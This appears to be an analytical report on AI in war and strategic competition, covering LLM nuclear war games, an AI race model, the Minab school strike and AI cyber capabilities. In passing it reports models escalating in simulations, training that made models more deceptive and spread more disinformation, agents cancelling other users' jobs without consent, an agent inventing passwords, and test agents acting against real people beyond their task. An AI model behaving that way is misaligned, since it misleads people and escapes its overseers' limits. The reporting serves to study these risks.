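Researchers began to publish war games with language models in 2024, and Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarises this early work. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared the choices of 107 national security experts with those of language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario, and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents.

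Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, thought most earlier studies were too short to show how reputation and learning affect a crisis. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

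In every turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and separately picked an action, so it could bluff. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Payne also built in accidents. An action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of coming out one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

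At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that an accident escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

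The rules of the game explain some of this escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap in severity, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. In some scenarios, a leader was also told that "this opportunity may not come again". A player that wanted to win therefore had good reason to escalate, but a real president would not gain territory in proportion to the severity of a nuclear strike.

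Deadlines had a large effect, at least on GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, and its win rate against the other models rose from 0% to 75% with deadlines. Payne cautioned that he could not fully isolate the effect of the deadlines because they came with different scenarios. A deadline shows a losing side that its last chance is near, much as the railway timetables did in 1914. This differs from the pressure of machine speed, because each model could still finish its reasoning before it moved. Of the games described here, only RAND's tested what happens when weapons react faster than their commanders.

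The identity of the players mattered as much as the pressure on them. In a scenario about the credibility of an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and neither went beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert. When Claude replaced one of the copies, the scenario led to the use of nuclear weapons within 19 turns. Each pairing played the scenario only once, so chance may explain part of the difference. If the result holds, changing one actor greatly changes the level of risk, whereas the single-actor test requires that such a change make little difference for a risk to count as structural.

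Payne's study had no human players, although the New York Post reported that the models were "more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts". Payne compared the models with the historical record, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But people playing a game with the same scoring and nothing real at stake might also use nuclear weapons more readily than presidents do. The comparison with the 107 experts is therefore better evidence of how models differ from people, although it covers one fictional crisis and models that are now several generations old.

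### The objection that no government would let a model decide

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues against taking such simulations literally. American law calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has that authority. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about using AI for nuclear decisions. The commentary adds that politicians are confident in their own judgement and would not hand over the most important decision of their lives to AI.

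Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He expects them to have more influence on earlier steps, such as selecting targets and judging how far an opponent has escalated. His results are relevant to those steps if models favor the same choices when advising as when playing, which the tournament did not test.

The objection has less force against flash war, because Scharre's argument concerns conventional weapons, where militaries do want machine speed. Fast conventional fighting could still put pressure on nuclear decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* explains that a government that fears losing within hours may plan to launch on warning or give junior officers authority to fire. AI Frontiers adds that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. AI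 helps to steer these weapons, but the warning is short because they evade sensors until they are close.

A human in the loop protects against a machine's mistake only if that person has time to question the machine and is willing to. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. An officer who trusted the system more, or had only a minute to decide, might have passed the warning on. Records from recent wars give some idea of how long people spend checking a machine's output.

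### A model of a race

Competition could make AI developers less careful even if every decision took months. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this with a simple model in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. It chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

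Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1 both start at complete safety, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01, and winning is worth 1, so it gains 0.01. It also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster, but only if it wins, which happens half the time, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team lowers its safety. The other team reasons in the same way, and both keep cutting until gain and loss are equal at *s* = 0.5, where winning is worth only 0.5 because the winner's AI fails half the time.

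For *n* teams, safety is *s* = µ / (*en*), or complete if µ is at least *en*. With five teams, it falls to 0.2. Each team now wins only a fifth of the time, so it seldom suffers from its own recklessness, but a small cut in safety improves its chance of winning just as much as before.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when every team knows every capability. The strongest team then always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a large lead can afford to be careful, and a team that is barely ahead cannot. For µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

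| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

The danger also shrinks as µ grows, because capability then matters more than cutting corners. In a third case, where each team knows only its own capability, the effect of extra teams can reverse, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

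If real competition works like this, AI companies' records should show them taking fewer precautions when a rival comes close and more when they have a clear lead. Precautions should also weaken as serious competitors enter, as hostility between them grows, and where skipping a test saves a lot of time. If a company with a secure lead steadily cut precautions, that would suggest another cause, such as a shortage of money or indifference.

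The model leaves out several incentives to be careful. Customers may avoid a dangerous product, courts may award damages, and testing may reveal a fault that would have slowed the team down later. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, which fits a contest for one decisive invention better than a market where companies release new products every few months.

The same equations can be used to test whether one actor could make a difference. Suppose that, in the two-team example without information, one team adopts complete safety on its own. If its rival doesn't notice and stays at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%, because the less careful team now usually wins. If the rival sees the commitment and believes it, it has less need to cut safety, and its best reply is to raise its own level to about 0.82. The chance of disaster then falls to about 12%.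 The careful team also does better than before, because it still wins a third of the time and its AI always works. Armstrong and colleagues did not examine this case, and the result depends on their assumptions, but it suggests that a race between two teams can look like nobody's fault mainly because neither team can verify what the other is doing.

### Training models to win an audience

Competition might also affect AI systems directly, if companies train them on whatever wins. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. Each model wrote two versions of each item, and 20 people simulated by another language model chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority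 chose. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version. Another model checked the results for falsehoods and other harms.

In El and Zou's headline results, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The models had been instructed to stay truthful.

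Two of these three comparisons combine results from different training runs. The 6.3% gain in sales, for example, came from a version of Llama whose deceptive claims rose by only 5.7%. The harms also started from low levels, so a large percentage can mean a small change. Results for four cases, each from one run of the second training method, give a clearer picture:

| Task and model | Gain in audience choices | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
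|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was Llama on social media, which became both more popular and more accurate. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits, misrepresentation and populism rose again. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

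El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions. People preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so the training made the pitches more persuasive to humans. It is uncertain whether deception would work as well outside the simulation, where buyers can return a product and readers can check a story. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise invented facts.

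The experiment also did not include a condition without competition. A monopolist that trained its model to hold people's attention could get the same result, so the finding is about rewarding approval instead of accuracy. Competition gives companies a reason to reward approval, but they can still refuse. When the two researchers tried to train a model on election material through OpenAI's service, the company's safeguards blocked the job.

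### Separate agents for separate people

A different problem appears when people each send their own AI agent into a shared space. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, patients seeking appointments at a full clinic, groups placing a joint order or booking, and programmers waiting to merge code before a deadline. They compared a single "coordinator" agent that served everyone with teams of agents that each served one user. By default, they ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario, with up to five recent models.

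The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. With the shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Teams that could not communicate achieved 7%. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of medication, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams. The gap was smaller in the programming setting, where Opus 5 teams delivered 81% of the possible value and the coordinator delivered 92%.

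Little of this resembles a race in which everyone cuts corners to win. In the largest computing teams, most agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Some GPT and Qwen agents aggressively stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. But the group as a whole usually scored higher in runs with such interference, perhaps because an agent had set priorities.

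Agents can waste a shared resource even when their goals don't conflict. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose between two services. Together the services could complete eight jobs if at least six agents chose one and at least two chose the other. Agents built on the same model tended to reason alike and choose the same service. For two of the models, groups did markedly better when the researchers gave each agent a different random number than when all nine received the same one. Each agent's own behaviour was almost unchanged, and the groups improved because the agents' choices no longer moved together. Armed forces or trading firms that rely on the same model could have a similar problem.

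The failures in *Worse Together* were often easy to repair. At the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. In the group orders, other agents nearly always sent the user's request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often acted before reading it. Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73.1% of runs, compared with 45.5% in repeats without the rule.

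That rule works like a circuit breaker on a stock exchange. One operator controls the platform and can make every agent wait, so whether harm occurs depends largely on that operator's decision. Paliskara and colleagues point out that shared systems that arise on their own may have no such operator, and rival militaries have none.

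## Records of wars fought with AI targeting systems

Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted Robert Work as expecting the United States to build autonomous weapons only if adversaries operating at machine speed put American forces at "an operational disadvantage". The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Evidence from wars since 2019 can test the remark's underlying predictions that automation shortens the time for decisions and that states adopt autonomous weapons because their rivals did.

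Most of the AI in these wars recommended targets and left the decision to attack to people. Robert Work helped start this use of AI in 2017 when, as US deputy secretary of defense, he set up Project Maven so that software could search drone video that analysts had no time to watch. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, which the American data company Palantir builds.

### From sensor data to an approved target

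Maven brings satellite images, radar, reports from informants and other data into one program. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven can suggest possible targets, help staff rank them, and work out the fuel and munitions a strike needs. Officers plan the strike by clicking and dragging, which takes minutes instead of hours or days. Pentagon officials stress that commanders decide whether to strike and that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself (The Yeshiva World, *TARGETING OVERHAUL*).

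Accounts differ on how much Anthropic's Claude, the language model inside Maven, contributes. Albergotti describes it as a tool that scans and summarises documents, while The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war.

People enter the process at different points depending on the target. The military uses AI mostly for targets that are moving or that nobody has identified yet. Fixed sites such as bases are usually "deliberate" targets, drawn from a list that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, has compiled over decades. Military lawyers examine the list, and reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare new satellite images with old ones.

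The reviewers matter because the software makes many mistakes. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Those figures are old for this technology, and newer versions may do better.

### How much faster decisions have become

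The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The total passed 13,000 within 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, according to a Central Command fact sheet that the institute cites. Klare reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons.

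Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI had shortened tasks from hours or days to seconds. Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said intelligence about threats now reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. Both men had reason to present the technology favorably, but the volume of strikes makes a large gain in speed believable.

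Faster processing can give people more time to decide, as it did for Conley's pilots, who had longer to react because the warning came sooner. But if software produces more targets and the number of reviewers and their hours stay the same, reviewers have less time for each target. Forty reviewers working twelve hours each would have an average of about 29 minutes per target for 1,000 targets, but less than three minutes for 10,000. Commanders can prevent this by hiring more reviewers or asking for fewer targets.

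Israel's campaign in Gaza from October 2023 is the best-known case in which commanders reportedly let officers approve AI-generated targets with little review. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, had said the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a system called Gospel produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that another system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the person was a man, although they knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. At that pace, one officer could approve the whole list in a little over 200 hours. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts had to check each target independently.

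No comparable figure exists for reviews in Iran. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, says operators had an "exceedingly small" window to check that targets were legitimate, but he does not say how long it was.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The teachers had just heard that the war had started and were calling parents to collect their children. Airwars (2026), an organisation that documents civilian deaths, reconstructed the strike from dozens of sources. A teacher in the schoolyard said the first missile struck at around 11:16 and a second hit the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff had moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and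 that the second missile hit that area.

Airwars identified at least 157 dead by name and counted at least 95 wounded. The dead included 123 children, none older than 13. Iran's state media first reported 168 deaths, but in April the local prosecutor lowered the total to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. The school taught both boys and girls, though news reports often call it a girls' school, and 73 of the pupils on the prosecutor's list were boys.

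The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. Satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. The school also had a business listing and a website with photographs of its pupils, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. An American intelligence analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people who chose the targets, partly because the US military's systems did not exchange information.

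Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026) reports that Central Command's officers created the coordinates from outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Sources in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describe alerts in the target-development software for users to verify old intelligence again. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed such warnings and approved the strikes. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

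### Whether AI was to blame

Former officials who spoke to Albergotti in March blamed people. They said that Minab was a deliberate target from a list that humans had built, and that humans had overlooked the new walls and the public listings. An AI system might well have found the school with an internet search.

Later reports gave AI a larger role. In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Pentagon investigators had found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting both contributed. O'Connor's summary of press reports also lists overreliance on AI among the causes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

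These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Maven cannot correct the military's official databases and so can work as designed while still carrying an old mistake through to a strike. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on preventing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He said AI that copies the existing procedure "can speed up that type of error". The evidence so far supports this smaller role for AI better than the idea that a model picked out the school. The mistake was years old and people had approved the target, but they were working at a pace the software had made possible.

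Since the strike, Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Lewis said militaries rarely ask for features like these and so don't get them.

### An inquiry without published findings

The military knew within a week that it had probably hit the school. By then, Cohen writes, it had completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment, which pointed to American responsibility. Normally the Defense Intelligence Agency would then review all the relevant intelligence, but by early July nobody had asked it to. One source said that leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when the agency's assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's account. The agency's director later lost his job. Another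 official said that a separate investigation had replaced the review.

A general from outside Central Command led that investigation and submitted a report in April, which Central Command did not release. In May Cooper said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July about two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings. According to ProPublica, Trump at first told reporters that Iran was responsible. He later said he doubted that there could be "a conclusive report". The Pentagon had still not released anything by 26 November. The military has publicly conceded only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base.

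### Who could have prevented it

The senior commanders who bypassed the warnings bear the most responsibility, if Cohen's sources are right. They knew the intelligence was old and could have ordered another check, which would have taken little time. At half an hour each, checking the first 1,000 targets would have taken 500 hours, or one twelve-hour shift for 42 people. None of the published accounts names these commanders.

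Other people made the mistake more likely. The Defense Intelligence Agency left a wrong entry in its data for years, even though a US government analyst had noticed the change. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth weakened the staff responsible for considering such errors. An American official quoted by WHYY said that cuts by Hegseth and DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting body, had shrunk the Pentagon's office for preventing civilian casualties by 90% and the equivalent staff for the Middle East by two-thirds. Palantir and the Maven office could have included the later safeguards from the start, though their customer had apparently not asked for them.

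The strike fails the single-actor test. A different decision by the commanders would probably have saved the school, and because the warnings also covered other targets in Iran, it would have lowered the risk across the whole opening bombardment. Washington also created most of the time pressure. In 1914 each army feared that its enemy would mobilise first, whereas the United States and Israel chose the day this war began. Delaying a day or two for checks might have sacrificed some surprise, but Iranian machines were not forcing them to hurry.

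A structural account explains more about why the commanders wanted so many targets so quickly. Cooper said AI let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", and an officer who slowed the process would have had to argue against that idea. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting in November.

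Haste and confusion also killed civilians before this technology existed. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew.

### Why armies have adopted autonomous weapons

The war in Ukraine is the most important test of Work's prediction, because both sides have strong reasons to copy what succeeds. Ukrainian engineers added autonomous guidance to drones mainly because Russian jamming cut the radio link between drone and pilot. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the drone steers itself over the last stretch. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%.

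So Russian jamming forced the change, and the speed of Russian machines had little to do with it. Both armies also counter jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable. Jamming can't affect the cable, and the pilot stays in control until impact.

Ukrainian companies have been slower to let software choose the target. A developer at Aero Center, a Ukrainian drone maker, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. His company and the others Air Force Times interviewed leave the final decision to a person because they consider the risk to civilians too high. This is some evidence against the view that competition always overrides safety, although companies have an interest in sounding careful when they talk to a newspaper.

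The United States has moved towards autonomous weapons without waiting for Work's conditions to be met. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She presented it as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. Hegseth promised American dominance in his "AI-first" strategy of January 2026. Rivalry motivated both plans, but neither was presented as a response to faster Chinese machines.

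Targeting software has also spread between allies. The Washington Institute describes reports that Central Command used a tool like Maven to help Saudi Arabia develop Houthi targets in Yemen. Central Command has also announced a joint military AI task force with the United Arab Emirates.

Ukraine could hardly give up guidance that works under jamming, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe were right that performance gains can feel essential in a contest. The claim that states buy these weapons only because their rivals did so first has weaker support. Settling it would take internal records of why governments bought them, and most of those records are secret.

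### Shorter decisions without a flash war

A flash war requires automated systems on both sides that react to each other. In Iran, American software helped people strike buildings, and Iranian commanders chose when to launch missiles in reply. Air defences that fire automatically at incoming drones come closer, but destroying a drone gives the other side's machines nothing new to react to.

India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, came closer to the feared setting in May 2025, when they attacked each other with missiles and many drones. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) warns that autonomous weapons could strike sites linked to nuclear forces and provoke nuclear retaliation. It says India launched such an attack in that war but gives no further details. If this is right, the target was extremely dangerous to attack, but the fighting did not escalate faster than people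 could make decisions. It lasted four days, with hours between the main rounds, and stopped after senior officers from the two armies spoke by telephone.

*AI-Generated "Intel" Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026) reports a near miss between the two countries involving an intelligence analysis that a person had written using false claims from an AI model. If the account is accurate, the danger came from people believing bad information, which could happen whether decisions were made quickly or slowly.

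The prediction of shorter decision times has held up well, but none of these wars has included the exchange between machines that Scharre described. That may be because few armed forces have yet fought an enemy with comparable automation. Iran and the Houthis could not match the American systems, so these wars provide little evidence of how a fight between American and Chinese forces would go.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

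In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Their statement did not define human control or cover earlier steps, such as judging whether a warning is real or preparing the list of options a president sees. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, argues that leaders under stress may trust such a list more than their own judgement. He notes that the principle still has no agreed definitions and no way to hold anyone to account.

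Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to the account Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human. The first statement would cover even a single drone, while the second might cover only the start of a war. Bessent did not explain what counts as major.

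Neither version would have protected the school in Minab, because people approved that strike. "Involved" could mean that someone reviews a strike carefully or clicks to approve it after 20 seconds. An effective rule would have to specify how old intelligence may be, who must check it and what happens when someone overrides a warning. One military could adopt such a rule for its own strikes without waiting for a rival to do the same.

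A flash war is harder for one country to prevent alone, since a military that slows its systems down may fear losing to one that doesn't. Kimball suggests that nuclear powers hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. Each government would still need a way to know that the others had installed them.

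## Tests and incident reports on AI in cyberattack and defence

Software already attacks and defends against other software on computer networks, with no drones or missiles to slow the exchange. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 prediction about cyber conflict, however, was mainly about when governments attack. They predicted that AI would help attackers more than defenders, which would increase the pressure on governments to break into rivals' networks early and so make a crisis escalate faster. They described the pressure to act early as "already-significant" in 2019.

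A chain like this can fail at any step. For example, AI could make criminals far more dangerous without changing how any government treats its rivals. If each of the three steps had a 70% chance of following from the one before, all three would hold only about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

### The cybersecurity dilemma

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, traced a long series of intrusions into American defence networks to hackers in China's army. According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked, the NSA then broke into the hackers' computers and found material on people they meant to target.

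The purpose was defensive, but an intruder who can read files can often also delete them or shut the machine down. A Chinese officer who discovered the Americans could not have told whether they intended only to read files or to do damage, and would have had a reason to prepare the same kind of access to American networks. The political scientist Ben Buchanan describes this problem in his book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. It arises partly because breaking into a well-defended network can take months, so a government that wants the option in a crisis has to start long before.

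AI could lead governments to break into their rivals' networks earlier or later. If software cuts the preparation for an attack from months to hours, a government can wait to break in until it needs to. But the rival's attack would also come with less warning, and the rival's network is one of the best places to look for warning signs, which is a reason to break in early. So even a large advantage for attackers would not necessarily make governments break in earlier.

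### What the tests measure

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

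AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help than these results suggest. Safeguards offer less protection with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In July AISI estimated that the best of these trailed the closed models by 4–7 months on offensive cyber tasks, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi did about as well on three new ranges as an Anthropic model from June. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights in November and cannot recall them.

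One developer's restraint therefore delays the spread of these capabilities by some months. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked whether AI would produce capabilities that spread easily and are useful for both attack and defence, and on this evidence it has.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, has called the recent progress a "major step change" in offensive capability (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*). That seems right, but tests on a cyber range measure only attack. Whether attackers gain more than defenders depends on what defenders can do with the same models.

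### Finding flaws and repairing them

Attackers and defenders both start by looking for flaws in software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested the use of AI for defence in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that searched large open-source programs without human help. Together the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11.

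After a patch is released, people still have to install it. Meanwhile, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong with the old version. Suppose attackers need 40 days to build a working attack from a patch, and a company needs 30 days to test and install it. The company is safe with ten days to spare. If AI made both sides ten times as fast, the attackers would need four days and the company three, so the company would still be safe. But if only the attackers became ten times as fast, the company would be exposed for 26 days.

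British officials fear something like the last case. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon started from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical problems. Defenders also have to keep systems running. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital can hardly let an agent restart its machines at any time. Defenders do have one large advantage, which is that a software maker can search its own code for flaws before anyone else sees it.

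Up to September 2026, defenders seemed to be coping. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain and three other countries, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, and Martin reported no comparable rise in attacks. This is evidence against a sudden collapse of defence, although some victims may not yet have noticed that they were attacked.

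The NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. It attributes the old weaknesses that AI can now uncover in organisations to "tech on the cheap". If that is correct, attackers have an advantage partly because organisations underspent on security for years.

### Criminals, spies and accidents

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same agent to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work in the second case. The AI also made things up, and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

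*China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) summarises what officials told The New York Times about intrusions at American agencies. A Chinese engineer released Artex in summer 2026 as a tool for cyber defence, and hackers adapted it for attack. It relies on outside AI models and uses AI agents to automate steps that used to need a person. Officials think hackers tied to China most likely used it against systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department, and that AI let them carry out several intrusions in quick succession. How much damage they did is unclear.

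Artex typically tries known flaws that the target has not yet patched. The engineer took the public code down in October, but copies still circulate, so by then removing it did little to reduce the risk. The agencies could do more, because if the hackers came in through known flaws, officials could have prevented the breaches by patching them, without any cooperation from Beijing or an AI company.

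None of this shows that AI has changed how governments treat each other. The extortion case is misuse, and spies wanted the CIA's files long before AI. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. The structural argument can hold even if their aims stay the same, but it requires AI to change what governments can do to each other and some government to treat a rival differently as a result. Faster spying is weak evidence that a government has done so.

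Several incidents in 2026 were accidents. In one of AISI's cyber tests, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests and by October had tightened its controls enough to resume most of them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. Such an accident could matter to the structural argument if it hit a foreign government's network during a crisis, because that government might mistake it for an attack.

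### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Encryption protects bank logins, private messages and military orders by relying on mathematical problems that would take too long to solve. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption used on the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

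Cryptographers have already designed newer standards, called post-quantum cryptography, to withstand quantum computers. These standards use different mathematics that does not have the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

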